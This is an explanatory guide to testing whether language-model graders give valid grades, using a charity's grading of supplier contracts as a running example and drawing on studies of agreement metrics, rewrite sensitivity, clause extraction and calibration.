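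Finally, a grade might be correct because the best reasons support it. A lone dissenter can then be right against a whole panel. Measuring agreement with the panel can't reveal when this happens, particularly since models tend to converge on the majority reading. BenGER's grader instructions include a rule of this kind, awarding comparable points to a solution that departs from the model answer if its reasoning is sound, but somebody still has to judge whether it is.

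Anyone who claims that a grader is "85% accurate" should therefore say whose grades counted as correct. The charity could reasonably have a lawyer decide what each clause permits, have the trustees decide how much it matters, and consult clients on the values that concern them most.

### Whether a correct grade exists when people disagree

A sceptic could object to all four standards on the grounds that a grade can be correct only if there is something for it to match. The notice period can be checked against a rule of 30 days, but for the fairness of keeping copies there are only people's judgements. Two readers who understand clause 11 perfectly can still give it a 3 and a 4, and neither the contract nor the value statement shows which grade is correct. On this view, there is no correct grade for fairness, and a test of how often a model is "right" measures only how often it agrees with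 the people who supplied the answers.

This argument shows only that two of the five grades are defensible. A grader that gave clause 9 a 5 for even-handedness under the trustees' rubric would be wrong by any trustee's standard, because the provider can change any term by posting on its website. A correct grade can therefore mean one within the range that careful readers would defend.

The charity can also report the disagreement. A grade of "3 or 4, depending on how much the retained copies matter" is more useful to the trustees than a 3.5, because they can see what the readers disagreed about.

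This reply still allows a grade to be wrong, but it doesn't always settle the decision. If the pass mark is 4, a range of 3 to 4 doesn't determine whether the contract passes, so the trustees must decide.

Comparing a model with people is pointless if the people disagree too much. Omar and colleagues recommend the comparison only where agreement among the people, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, is at least 0.2. In their simulations, a model that answered at random never passed the test when human alpha was above 0.1, but sometimes passed when alpha was lower.

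They also distinguish two purposes that need different tests. An organisation that needs one grade per document wants a model to preserve what the human graders have in common. An organisation that wants to represent a range of views should reject a model that increases agreement within a panel, because it hides real differences. The charity needs the first kind of test for its pass or fail decisions, and the second if it wants its reports to show where readers differ.

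### Measures of agreement with people

Suppose people graded five contracts 5, 4, 4, 3 and 2, so that three pass. The table compares these grades with those of three invented graders, whose grades do not change from run to run.

| Grader | Grades | Correlation | Mean error | Average lean | Same pass or fail result | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One point too severe | 4, 3, 3, 2, 1 | 1.00 | 1.0 | −1.0 | 60% | 0.29 |
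| Always a 3 | 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 | undefined | 1.0 | −0.6 | 40% | 0 |
| Wrong near the pass mark | 5, 4, 3, 4, 2 | 0.81 | 0.4 | 0 | 60% | 0.17 |

The severe grader has a perfect correlation, yet it gives every contract the wrong grade and fails two that should pass. Its mean error, the average distance between its grades and the people's, is 1.0, which reveals the problem. But the grader that always gives a 3 also has a mean error of 1.0, and its grades don't separate good contracts from bad ones. The average lean keeps the sign of each error, so errors in opposite directions cancel out.

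Cohen's kappa measures agreement on categories, such as pass and fail, after allowing for chance:

kappa = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e).

Here p_o is the share of contracts on which the grader and the people agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance. People pass 60% of the contracts and the severe grader passes 20%. If both passed contracts at random at those rates, they would agree on 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 44% of them. They agree on 60%, so kappa is (0.60 − 0.44) / (1 − 0.44) = 0.29. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce.

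The third grader has the smallest mean error but a lower kappa than the severe grader, because both of its mistakes put a document on the wrong side of the pass mark. An organisation that uses grades to accept or reject contracts should look at both kappa and mean error, and treat a correlation on its own as weak evidence.

BenGER shows that graders can rank systems similarly but pass very different shares of answers. Six models graded legal answers from twelve AI systems. One was the main grader, and the other five each ranked the systems almost as it did, with rank correlations between 0.92 and 0.97. But the share of answers that passed ranged from 58% when Claude Opus 4.7 graded to 88% when Qwen3.5 did.

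Agreement with people is evidence of convergent validity, which means that a measure matches other accepted measures of the same thing. A grader also needs discriminant validity, which means that it grades separate criteria separately. The halo effect undermines this. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* reports, for example, that models often mix up fluency and relevance. Face validity is the weakest kind and means only that the grades and reasons look sensible to a reader.

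Even agreement with people can be misleading. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* tested judges that were blind to the quality they were supposed to assess, and they still reproduced between 55% and 67% of the labels in five public collections. If a model matched the trustees on 65% of contracts, the charity would need to know how often a crude rule would have matched them, such as giving longer contracts higher grades.

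### Testing whether a model can replace a human grader

None of these measures has an obvious threshold. A kappa of 0.5 might be poor for finding renewal dates and excellent for judging fairness, where people would do no better. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) therefore compares the model with individual people. The test needs at least three human graders and between 50 and 100 documents.

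Suppose three trustees give a contract a 2, a 3 and a 4, and the model gives it a 3. The test works as follows:

1. Set aside one trustee, here the one who gave the 2.
2. Measure how far that trustee and the model are from the other two trustees. The trustee's distance is √((1² + 2²) / 2) = 1.58 and the model's is √((0² + 1²) / 2) = 0.71, so the model is closer on this contract. A tie counts for both.
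3. Repeat this for every contract. The model might be at least as close on 62% of them, and the trustee on 70%.
4. Subtract an allowance from the trustee's figure, because a model is much cheaper than a person. With an allowance of 15 percentage points, the model has to beat 55%.
5. Use a statistical test to check that the model's lead over this lower figure is unlikely to be luck. If so, the model wins against that trustee.
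6. Set aside each of the other trustees in turn. The model passes if it wins against at least half of them.

In this example, the model could beat the trustee despite being the worse grader. Passing the test means the model is good enough for its price, and the allowance determines how much worse it may be.

On nine of the ten datasets that Calderon and colleagues used, at least one of the six models they tried passed. Those models, such as GPT-4o, are now old.

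Omar and colleagues' newer test drops the requirement that the same people grade every document. It repeatedly draws three human grades for each document, replaces one with the model's grade and recalculates alpha. The model passes if the mixed panel's disagreement is reliably no more than 10% higher than the human panel's. If human alpha is 0.60, for example, the disagreement is 0.40, so alpha may fall by 0.04, to 0.56.

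The researchers tested 18 models on 20 collections of text, images, audio and video. The models passed in 35% of combinations with a standard prompt, and in 47% when each used its best prompt. The result depended more on the task than on the model. No model passed on a collection about persuasiveness, although people's alpha there was 0.31.

One collection contains ethical judgements about real-life anecdotes, a task closer to grading fairness than most of the others. Alpha among the human annotators was 0.38. Replacing one person with Gemini 3.1 Pro raised it to 0.45, while using the small Llama 3.2 instead lowered it to 0.08. A current model can evidently follow a community's shared moral judgements about as well as a typical member, at least for short stories about everyday life. Contracts are longer, and their unfairness often depends on how several clauses work together.

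Some evidence suggests that more accurate models are more likely to pass the test. On one collection of images with known correct labels, nine combinations of model and prompt were at least as accurate as the average person, and eight of them passed. None of the 36 less accurate combinations did. But the test can't detect errors that people and models share. If the trustees and the model all miss that clause 9 lets the provider raise the price, the model will pass.

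Omar and colleagues found that about 100 items are often enough. The charity would need 300 human gradings, and it probably has fewer contracts than that. An organisation with hundreds of suppliers could manage it.

### Steady graders that disagree with people

Tiwari (2026), in *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, measured how repeatable models' scores were and how well they agreed with people's scores for the same answers. GPT-2, a very small language model, wrote 300 answers to 100 questions on facts, instructions, mathematics, reasoning and writing. Nine people scored each answer from 0 to 100. Two models small enough to run on a user's own computer scored each answer three times with a fixed rubric.

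| | Llama 3 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Same score in all three runs | 97.3% | 92.3% |
| Correlation with the people's average | 0.28 | 0.34 |
| Mean error (out of 100) | 27.7 | 18.6 |
| Average lean | +23.0 | +9.5 |

Llama, the more repeatable model, was further from the human grades than Qwen by every measure. On the charity's scale, its mean error would be about 1.1 grades, compared with about 0.7 for Qwen. Subtracting Llama's average bias from its scores would bring them closer to the human ones, but it wouldn't improve Llama's ranking of the answers.

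The two models' scores also correlated more strongly with each other (0.53) than with the people's scores. If the charity checked one model's grades against another's, it could mistake shared errors for accuracy.

The nine people agreed almost perfectly (average pairwise correlation 0.97), so human disagreement doesn't explain the gap. People would agree less about whether a contract is fair, so this task is easier in one respect than grading contracts. Both models are also small and old, and a current model would very likely do better. But they made these large errors while giving almost identical scores in three runs, so steady scores on contracts wouldn't rule out similar errors.

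An experiment with political speeches is closer to the charity's task because it concerned values. *Poking the LLMs*, a post by Pretnar Žagar on the University of Helsinki's website, describes how researchers compared OpenAI models with people at naming the values that parliamentary speeches express. They ran one model ten times on 20 British speeches, with the temperature at 0.2. Only three values differed between runs, but only eight of the model's values matched the human annotator's.

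The model used only six values, and four of them (collaboration, adaptability, education and accountability) made up 55 of its 58 assignments. It was steady largely because it kept giving the same few answers, like the grader that always gives a 3.

The evidence is limited. The British speeches had only one annotator, and the project had found that people rarely agree about values in text, so a second annotator might also have matched the first poorly. The post gives the model as GPT-4o mini in one place and GPT-3.5 in another, and both are long out of date. The task was to find values, which is different from grading how well a text lives up to them. Still, the experiment suggests a quick check that needs no human grades. If nearly all the charity's contracts get the same grade for a value, the trustees should read a few to see whether they are alike.

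#### Repeatability and bias in 21 models

*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 models from nine companies, including leading models as of April 2026. At temperature 0, the models made about 541,000 judgments about which of two answers was better. The answers came from three collections: MT-Bench, which records experts' preferences between chatbot answers; JudgeBench, in which one answer is objectively correct; and RewardBench, which pairs a chosen answer with a rejected one.

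Position bias was measured by presenting the same pairs in both orders, so a fair judge should choose each position half the time. Qwen 3 8B had a repeatability of 0.992 out of 1, the highest of the 16 models tested for both repeatability and position bias, but it favoured one position in about 69% of its choices. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.988 and favoured one position in about 63%. A judge that always chose the first answer would be perfectly repeatable, even though its choices would not depend on what the answers said.

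If the charity puts two suppliers' contracts in one prompt and asks which is fairer, it should ask again with the order reversed, because the order may affect the answer. This problem doesn't arise when the grader reads one contract at a time.

Norman and colleagues also show how much simple agreement can overstate a judge's performance. Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed with the experts on 84.9% of the MT-Bench comparisons, but its kappa was only 0.51. The researchers attribute the gap to chance agreement, which can explain only part of it. With three equally common verdicts (the first answer, the second or a tie), chance agreement would be a third, and 84.9% would give a kappa of 0.77. The agreement figure leaves out comparisons that the experts called a tie, while kappa appears to include them, so ties probably account for much of the gap. The charity would overstate its grader's performance in the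 same way if it left out the contracts its trustees found hard to grade.

A judge's performance on one kind of question poorly predicted its performance on another. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth on the experts' preferences and 20th on objective correctness. The table shows kappa for three generations of OpenAI models.

| Model | Objective correctness | Experts' preferences |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.31 | 0.45 |
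| GPT-4.1 | 0.49 | 0.45 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.61 | 0.46 |

The newer models were much better at recognising correct answers but hardly better at matching preferences. Disagreement among the experts may have left little room for improvement. The researchers also switched off extended reasoning in the models that have it, so a grader that reasons first could do better. Even so, an organisation shouldn't assume that a newer model that is better at factual questions is also better at judging fairness.

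Han and colleagues' study suggests one reason models and people grade differently. One sentence, based on the line "Right, right, oh my god, that's a lot", described the interviewer as astonished. People scored it 4.89 out of 5 for overall quality, but the grader gave it a 2 for faithfulness because the description went beyond the literal words. Another sentence turned "Mmm, for math teacher. Yeah, okay" into a description of extensive teaching experience. People gave it 2.22 and the grader gave it a 5.

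Grading a contract for fairness also requires considering consequences that its clauses don't state. Clause 9 doesn't mention prices, but it lets the provider raise them. A grader that accepts only what a clause states could dismiss this as speculation and give the contract too high a grade.

### German law exams

BenGER is the closest of these studies to grading contracts, because its graders applied a detailed rubric to long legal texts. For each of 15 legal cases, the researchers selected one solution by a person working without AI, one by a person who was allowed to use AI and one by a language model. Three reviewers graded each answer without knowing its origin, and the person who had written the case graded each answer separately. The main AI grader, GPT-5.4-mini, scored ten qualities for a total of up to 100 points, with a pass mark of 50.

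| Comparison with people | 30 human-written answers | 15 machine-written answers |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation with the reviewers' average | 0.76 | 0.64 |
| Kappa for pass or fail | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Mean error (out of 100) | 10.8 | 13.1 |
| Replacement test against the other reviewers | Passed (3 of 5 reviewers) | Failed (0 of 5) |
| Replacement test against the case's author | Passed (3 of 5 reviewers) | Failed (0 of 5) |

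The last row comes from a version of Calderon and colleagues' test that treats one expert's grades as the standard. The model wins against a reviewer if its grades are as close to the expert's as the reviewer's are, within an allowance of 20 percentage points. Nagl and colleagues call this stricter than the 15 points they used for the other reviewers, but a larger allowance makes the test easier for the model. They report that either allowance would have given the same result.

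On the human-written answers, the model was about as good a substitute for a reviewer as the test requires. Its mean error was 10.8 points, less than half a grade on the charity's scale. Across all 45 answers, the reviewers' highest and lowest scores for the same answer were 23.9 points apart on average. Of the five other models tested, only Claude Opus 4.7 also passed the test against the reviewers.

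The reviewers agreed with each other about as well on machine-written answers as on the ones people wrote without AI, so confusion among them doesn't seem to explain the poorer result on machine-written answers. The model's errors on these answers went in both directions, with an average bias of only about half a point, so adding or subtracting a constant wouldn't help. The errors weren't mainly random variation between runs either, since the scores had a standard deviation of only 3.45 points when the researchers repeated the grading of these answers three times.

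Both test results are uncertain because each reviewer graded only 7 to 21 answers, far fewer than the test's designers recommend. On human-written answers, the 95% interval for the share of reviewers the model beats runs from 15% to 95%, so the pass is only a promising sign. Small samples also make the test harder to pass, which could explain part of the failure on machine-written answers. But the correlation, kappa and mean error were also worse on those answers, and all six models beat fewer reviewers.

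Exam answers are still easier to grade than contracts in one respect, because the graders had a model answer for each case and none exists for an even-handed storage contract. Contracts also increasingly contain machine-written passages, which suppliers may not disclose. An organisation that tests its grader only on older contracts written by people could therefore get better results than it will on next year's contracts. To guard against this, it can include recent contracts and known machine-written drafts in the test and report the results for each group separately.

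## Whether the grade follows the substance of the text

Comparing a model's grades with people's takes dozens of documents that people have already graded. An easier check is to edit one document and grade it again, because the editor usually knows which way the grade should move.

A grader has to pass two tests. In the substance test, an editor changes a clause in a way that matters, and the grade should change. In the presentation test, the editor changes only how the document reads, and the grade should stay the same.

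### Two edits to the storage contract

The rewritten storage contract earned a 5 for user control, a 3 for even-handedness and a 4 for environmental responsibility. Suppose it contains this clause:

> Clause 12. The Provider may share the Customer's files with its business partners with the Customer's consent.

To test substance, a trustee deletes "with the Customer's consent" from the contract. The sentence still reads well, but the provider can now pass files about the charity's clients to any company it calls a partner. The grade for user control should fall far below the pass mark of 4. If it falls to 2, the average of the three grades drops from 4.0 to 3.0 and the contract fails.

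For the presentation test, the trustee restores the missing words and adds an opening paragraph:

> Your trust means everything to us. We believe that people come first, that partnerships should be fair, and that we all share a duty to care for the planet.

The paragraph mentions all three of the charity's values but gives the charity no new rights, so the grades should stay at 5, 3 and 4. The trustee has to avoid wording such as "We will never share your files without asking", because that is a promise, and a grader could have good reason to change the grades for it.

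*Style Wins, Substance Loses* (2026), a study of models that judge research ideas, puts the presentation test in symbols. If S is the substance of a text, T its presentation and J(S, T) the grade, then for any two presentations of the same substance

J(S, T₂) − J(S, T₁) should be close to 0.

In the same notation, the substance test requires J(S₂, T) − J(S₁, T) to be clearly negative when S₂ is worse for the charity than S₁. Both tests are necessary because a grader that gives every contract a 3 passes the presentation test, and a grader that reacts to any change of wording will often pass the substance test.

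Random variation between runs complicates both. If single grades have a standard deviation of 0.63, as in the earlier ten runs, and the trustee runs each version ten times, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of 0.63 × √(2/10) = 0.28. A fall from 5 to 2 would be too large to attribute to chance, but a rise of 0.3 after the warm paragraph could easily be chance. With fifty runs of each version, the standard error falls to 0.13.

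### How graders do on the two tests

*Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) describes a free tool from the RAND Corporation that generates such edits automatically. A model either rewrites a text so that it clearly breaks the rubric or changes only its layout, wording or length. People can review the edited texts before they are graded.

The team tried four graders, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They did fairly well on yes-or-no questions about whether an answer was harmful, and less well on scoring school essays from 1 to 6. After a paraphrase that kept the meaning, Gemini gave only 40% of the essays the expected score. In two of the three collections with layout tests, extra spaces, blank lines and indentation caused more errors than paraphrasing did. Each test used only about ten texts. On the essays, every model's average error was below half a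 point, so most of the misses were probably small. Still, text copied from a PDF often has stray spaces and line breaks, so the charity should convert all its contracts in the same way before grading them.

Small models' grades can depend very little on the substance of the text. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a model wrote pairs of answers, with one answer in each pair meant to satisfy a criterion and the other meant to violate it. Qwen2.5 7B then judged each answer separately. Across 493 pairs, its verdict changed in the right direction in 37.7%, changed in the wrong direction in 17.8%, and stayed the same in the rest. Tossing a coin for every answer would give about 25%, 25% and 50%.

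Deletions are especially hard to catch because nothing on the page looks wrong. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) tested graders on clinical notes with missing facts. Rewording the prompt, changing the scope of the criteria and taking a vote among runs all failed to produce usable detection. More reasoning helped only partly. One method that worked was to list the facts from the consultation and ask the grader for a verdict on each. The charity has no transcript to check a contract against, so its rubric has to list what to look for, with questions such as "Does the provider need the customer's consent before sharing files?"

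A model may also miss a deletion because it knows what contracts usually contain. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) hid one clause in each of a set of contracts, then asked models who should win a dispute and what the hidden clause said. The models often picked the right winner from a neutral description of the dispute alone. Seeing the rest of the contract improved their reconstruction of the clause by 7.3 percentage points, to 61%, so most of their success came from knowing what such contracts usually contain. A grader with the same expectations could assume that clause 12 still requires consent after the trustee has removed the requirement.

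### CLAUSE: flaws planted in contracts

*Better Call CLAUSE* (Roy Choudhury, Chandramouli and colleagues, 2025) presents CLAUSE, the largest test of this kind on contracts. It was built from two public collections and has more than 7,500 altered contracts containing about 24,000 planted flaws. As an example of what a missing term can cost, the paper cites a case in which the lack of a waiver led to a liability of $14.5 million, over twenty times the contract's fee.

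The flaws are ambiguous language, omissions, misused terms, broken structure and direct inconsistencies. Each of these five types has two versions, one conflicting with another part of the contract and one with the law, which makes ten categories. Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote the alterations while playing roles such as compliance officer or legal editor. With another set of prompts, Gemini then compared each alteration with the relevant law or clauses and discarded any that wasn't a meaningful contradiction.

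A legal expert confirmed that the categories occur in practice. Three language technology researchers checked a quarter of the alterations, accepted 98.6% of those they checked, and agreed almost perfectly with each other. Their agreement shows that a careful reader can see the flaws, but lawyers might have thought some of the flaws unimportant.

Four models then answered yes or no to whether a contract contained any discrepancy. The table covers omissions that conflict with another part of the contract, in the collection of longer commercial agreements. Its middle column can be derived from the published scores, though they don't include it directly.

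| Model | Altered contracts flagged | Unaltered contracts flagged | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96% | about 95% | 50% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 72% | about 73% | 49% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 68% | about 88% | 39% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 49% | about 81% | 34% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged nearly every contract, so it caught nearly all the altered ones. Roy Choudhury and colleagues rank it first by F1, a score that penalizes both missed flaws and false alarms. Its F1 on this collection was 0.63 to 0.65, but answering "yes" for every contract would have scored about 0.66.

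Real contracts have flaws, so some of the apparent false alarms may have been right. But that wouldn't explain why two of the models flagged the altered versions less often than the originals. The models are small and dated, and "is anything wrong here?" is a much vaguer question than a criterion in a good rubric. The result is a strong reason not to ask a grader that question, but weaker evidence about how a current model would handle clause 12.

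In a harder task, the models had to locate each flaw, explain it and, for legal conflicts, cite the law. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which was also one of the four models tested, scored the explanations from 0 to 5. Average scores were 3.5 to 4.4 for clarity, but only 1.4 to 2.6 for completeness and 2.2 to 3.1 for legal reasoning. Even the best model cited the right law less than 14% of the time. Showing the models a worked example helped them find more flaws but also made them raise more false alarms. Because models did the scoring, the exact figures should be read with some caution, but they give trustees reason not to assume that a clear, confident explanation of a grade is complete.

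### ContractEval: clauses that models miss

A grader can't respond to a change in a clause it overlooks. *ContractEval* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested how well 19 models could find 41 kinds of clause, such as renewal terms and licences, in 102 commercial contracts. Law students supervised by lawyers had marked the correct passages. In about 70% of the 4,128 questions, the contract had no such clause, and the correct answer was "no related clause".

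The first column of figures below comes straight from the results. The other two follow approximately from the published scores.

| Model | Clause exists, but the answer is "no related clause" | Clause exists, and the model quotes it in full | No clause exists, but the model quotes something |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 7% | 69% | 20% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3% | 62% | 32% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1% | 71% | 48% |
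| Qwen3 8B | 25% | 41% | 6% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro almost never denied that a clause existed, but it quoted text in about half the cases where there was no relevant clause. Qwen3 8B, a small open model, made the opposite mistake. A compressed version, which needs less computing power, wrongly answered "no related clause" for 31% of the existing clauses. If a rubric treats a contract's silence as the absence of a right, Qwen would tend to grade contracts too low, and Gemini could give credit for protections that aren't there.

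GPT-4.1 gave an incomplete or wrong passage for roughly a quarter of the existing clauses. Many of the incomplete quotations may be harmless, since the marked passages can be long. But an incomplete quotation can easily omit a qualification at the end of a sentence, like the consent requirement in clause 12.

Performance was worse on rare and long clauses. Letting the open models reason before they answered generally made their quotations more concise but less often correct, although Qwen3 8B improved slightly.

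### Newer models

Later models find more, though differences in scoring rule out an exact comparison. *A Few Good Clauses* (Lincoln, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models extract 26 kinds of information from 24 contracts that lawyers had labelled. GPT-5.4 found 90% of the labelled items, while Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each found 86%. Only 69% of what GPT-5.4 extracted was correct, compared with 78% for each of the other two. The scoring accepted partial overlap for clauses but was strict about the format of dates and sums, so some of the errors are trivial. Lincoln and colleagues work for Onit, whose own small model narrowly came first in the test.

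Models are still much worse at recognising what is wrong with a clause than at finding the clause. *XLaw-JP-27B* (2026) includes a test with 189 clauses from Japanese model contracts and their official commentary. The model being tested reads a scenario and one clause, then lists the risks for its client and suggests a revision. Claude Opus 5.5 covered 48% of the points in the commentary. XLaw-JP-27B, a smaller model specialised in Japanese law, covered about half as many as Opus and did worst on clauses unfavourable to the client, the ones a charity would most want to catch.

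A commentary is only one possible list of good points, and Opus both wrote the checklists and graded the answers. Even so, a current model with only one clause to read left out more than half of the points the specialists considered worth raising. The charity would be wise to put the risks it cares about in the rubric rather than rely on the grader to identify them.

### "Judging It, Washing It": the same facts in better words

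The best evidence on the presentation test comes from climate reports. *Judging It, Washing It* (Chuang, Chuang and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o-mini to score European companies' answers to the Carbon Disclosure Project about their emissions targets and progress, and compared two scoring methods. In numerical rating, the model scored each answer from 1 to 5, guided by one example of a top answer. In pairwise comparison, the model compared each answer with 24 others, and the answer's score was the percentage of comparisons it won.

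The researchers then had the same model rewrite answers from 100 companies outside the project's "A List" of leaders to make them look greener. In one version the model had to keep both the facts and the length, in another it had to keep the facts but not the length, and in the third it had no limits. The gap in the table is the difference between the 100 companies' scores and those of the A List, as a fraction of the scale.

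| Version of the answers | Average rating | Average wins | Gap, rating | Gap, comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.96 | 48.2% | 0.17 | 0.24 |
| Facts and length kept | 3.20 | 50.8% | 0.11 | 0.18 |
| Facts kept | 3.52 | 58.7% | 0.03 | 0.11 |
| No limits | 3.59 | 61.8% | 0.02 | 0.08 |

Pairwise comparison withstood the rewriting better than numerical rating. When the rewriting preserved facts and length, comparison scores rose by 2.6% of the scale and numerical ratings by 6%. When the model could write at greater length, comparison kept nearly half of the original gap between ordinary companies and leaders, while rating kept less than a fifth. Much of this advantage came from comparison starting with a wider gap. Under the strictest limits, the gap narrowed by 0.06 with both methods.

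A rise of 0.56 in the average rating is serious for anyone who uses a pass mark, since it would lift a rating of 3.5 above 4. Weak answers gained the most, and few rewritten answers scored much above 4.

Not all of the rise was a mistake by the grader. Its instructions were to reward clarity, and some of the originals were in poor English. The rewriting model also sometimes broke its limits and invented achievements, which a grader can't detect from the text alone. No expert had judged what grades the new versions deserved. An organisation that runs the presentation test should first decide whether clear writing is part of what it values. A charity might reasonably want contracts that its staff can understand, but it should grade that under a separate criterion so that clarity can't raise the grade for user control.

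Rewrites gained an average of 0.125 points more for each 10% of added length. To see whether length itself was the cause, Chuang and colleagues doubled the original answers by repeating them word for word, and most of the scores fell. Length alone therefore doesn't seem to raise this grader's scores, although repetition is an unusual way to lengthen an answer, and the test is weak evidence about the effect of adding new, reassuring text.

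In pairwise comparison, an average contract wins about half its comparisons however good or bad the whole group is, so a supplier could score well only because the others are worse. The method suits choosing between suppliers, but to apply a pass mark the charity still needs to rate each contract against a fixed rubric.

### Promises that another clause takes back

A reassuring sentence can mislead readers when the document's terms contradict it. In *Privacy Washing*, Brackin (2026) looked for privacy policies that make a commitment in one place and describe a practice that undermines it in another. Notion's policy, for example, says that the company doesn't disclose user information to advertise other companies' products on its service. Elsewhere it says that the company discloses online identifiers through advertising services in a way that may count as a sale under California law. Both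 statements could be legally defensible, but someone who read only the first would get the wrong impression.

In Brackin's method, three models split each policy into short statements and label them as commitments or practices. Filters discard unrelated pairs of commitments and practices, and three models vote on whether the remaining pairs are contradictions. For 123 policies from 2026, the filters reduced 95,585 possible pairs to 293. The panel confirmed 32 of these as contradictions, in 15 policies (12%). Among 115 policies from 2015, the method found contradictions in 42 (37%). The two searches used different filters, so the figures don't show that policies have improved. A later search with other models applied the same filters to both collections and judged more of the pairs. It found contradictions in 20% of the 2026 policies and 41% of the 2015 policies.

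No privacy lawyer has checked the verdicts, and the panel may miss many contradictions. In an earlier pilot, a human reviewer judged 45 of 71 suspicious pairs to be real contradictions. The panel dismissed 57 of the 71, so it must have rejected at least 31 of those 45. If models overlook contradictions when the two sentences are side by side, a grader reading a long contract in one pass will probably overlook more. A rubric can reduce this risk by specifying which text counts, for instance by giving a general promise no credit if a specific clause permits the opposite.

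Checking for contradictions perversely favours companies that promise little, because a company that promises nothing can't contradict itself. The models extracted only three commitments from Airbnb's whole policy, and the panel confirmed no contradictions in it. Brackin calls this "commitment avoidance", but warns that the count may partly reflect how the models labelled the statements. A charity that deducted points for contradictions without also rewarding firm commitments would favour the suppliers that commit to least.

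### A good text and good conduct

A grader can pass both tests and still give the charity no information about how a company behaves. *PrivAudit* (Dawoud, Krishnamurthy and Aggarwal, 2026) compared grades with behaviour for 998 websites. GPT-4o scored the sites' privacy policies from 0 to 3 on completeness, usability and legal accuracy, using a rubric based on California's privacy law. It also recorded what each policy claimed about selling data and respecting visitors' choices. Its answers matched the researchers' labels 97% of the time on a sample of 100 policies. An automated browser then visited the sites and recorded their cookies, the small files that websites store on a visitor's device. The comparisons below cover sites subject to the law.

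- Of 187 sites that said they didn't sell personal data and that set cookies, 95 loaded advertising cookies controlled by other companies as soon as the page opened.
- Of 394 sites with policies that scored at least 2 for completeness and usability, 172 set five or more advertising cookies on the first visit. The median number was the same as for all the sites.
- Of 110 sites that claimed to honour a browser signal refusing the sale of data, 43 set just as many advertising cookies when the browser sent the signal.

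The last figure excludes sites that set no advertising cookies in one of the two conditions, including any that stopped setting them when they received the signal. The 43 sites are 28% of all 151 with such a claim and cookie data. Dawoud and colleagues also stress that a cookie doesn't prove a sale or a breach of the law, and they treat the mismatches as reasons to look more closely.

The high-scoring policies weren't necessarily misleading. The rubric rewarded clear disclosure, so a company that openly described heavy tracking could score well. The grade could be entirely correct for the policy, and a reader would be wrong only to treat it as a measure of how little the company tracks people.

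A customer can usually enforce a contract, unlike a privacy policy, so the charity's grade for user control describes what the provider must do and what the charity could demand if it didn't. But the grade doesn't show whether the provider really deletes files within 90 days, as clause 11 promises. To find out, the trustees would need an independent audit or some other record of what the provider has done.

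## Calibration: correcting grades with human judgements

Suppose a federation of charities uses the rubric to grade 1,000 supplier contracts for even-handedness. The grader flags the 200 that score below the pass mark of 4. The federation wants to know how many contracts really breach the value, and how far it can trust any single flag. A carefully built reference set can help with both questions.

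### Building a reference set

The reference set should be a random sample of the documents that the organisation will grade. Contracts that the lawyers have already reviewed are convenient, but they are probably the troublesome ones, and the grader may make different mistakes on the rest. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, sets out steps for combining model grades with human ones and insists on random sampling because the statistical corrections assume it.

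A random sample contains few rare cases. If 14% of the contracts breach the value, 120 random contracts include about 17 breaches, too few to show how often the grader misses one. The federation can sample some groups more heavily, as long as it records the sampling rates. Suppose its readers check 60 of the 200 flagged contracts and 60 of the 800 others. Each flagged contract they check then stands for 200 / 60 = 3.33 contracts, and each of the others for 13.33. If they find 34 breaches among the flagged contracts and 2 among the others, the estimated total is 34 × 3.33 + 2 × 13.33 = 140. Without the weights, the estimated breach rate would be 30% instead of 14%. Borderline contracts, with grades of 3 or 4, are also worth sampling more heavily, because a random sample would include few of them.

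A model can give high grades to documents that look good but contain a fatal flaw. *SoK* (Nagl, October 2026), a review of research on grading open-text legal answers, describes a Polish study in which a model graded three draft judgments. The model had the official committee's criteria and the correct legal analysis, and it gave the drafts 85 to 90 points out of 100. The committee had given them 8 to 37 points and failed all three for fundamental errors.

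Several people should grade each document without seeing the model's grade or each other's, because graders who know an earlier grade tend to agree with it. Nagl cites a 1968 study in which 17 American law professors graded the same essays. A single professor's grades had a reliability of 0.58, while the average of all 17 reached 0.96. Applying the formula for averaging runs to these graders gives a reliability of about 0.81 for a panel of three.

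The federation should keep every grade as well as the average, since more than one grade may be defensible. In one study that the review cites, model judges performed up to 31% worse when they were chosen by how well they matched a single forced label for each item.

Finally, the federation splits the set in two, using one part to improve the prompt and the rubric and leaving the other unopened until that work is finished. Arawjo considers it cheating even to look informally at the disagreements and then make a small change to the prompt. The prompt then fits those particular documents, so the grader makes smaller errors on them than on others. Contracts from one supplier often share most of their wording, so they should all go into the same part.

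Some kinds of calibration change the standard as well as the grades. For example, a statistical program could choose the criterion weights that best reproduce the readers' grades. Nagl treats such a change as a grading decision that the examiner has to approve, and here the trustees would have to approve it.

### How often developers validate legal graders

Nagl expects a developer to compare the grader's grades with blind, independent human grades, and to judge how well the grader agrees with people relative to how well those people agree with each other. Calibration and the final test need separate data, and calibration needs to be repeated when the model changes.

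Few studies do all of this. Of the 19 evaluations of automatic graders for legal answers in the review's table, seven don't report how consistent the human grades were, so readers can't tell whether the model disagrees with people more than people disagree with each other. One evaluation compared its grader only with other models. Another used three exam scripts that had all passed, so it couldn't show whether the grader recognises a failing answer. Even studies that report both model-human and human-human agreement often compare the model with the average of several people, but each person with another individual. This makes the model look better because an average is steadier than one person's grades.

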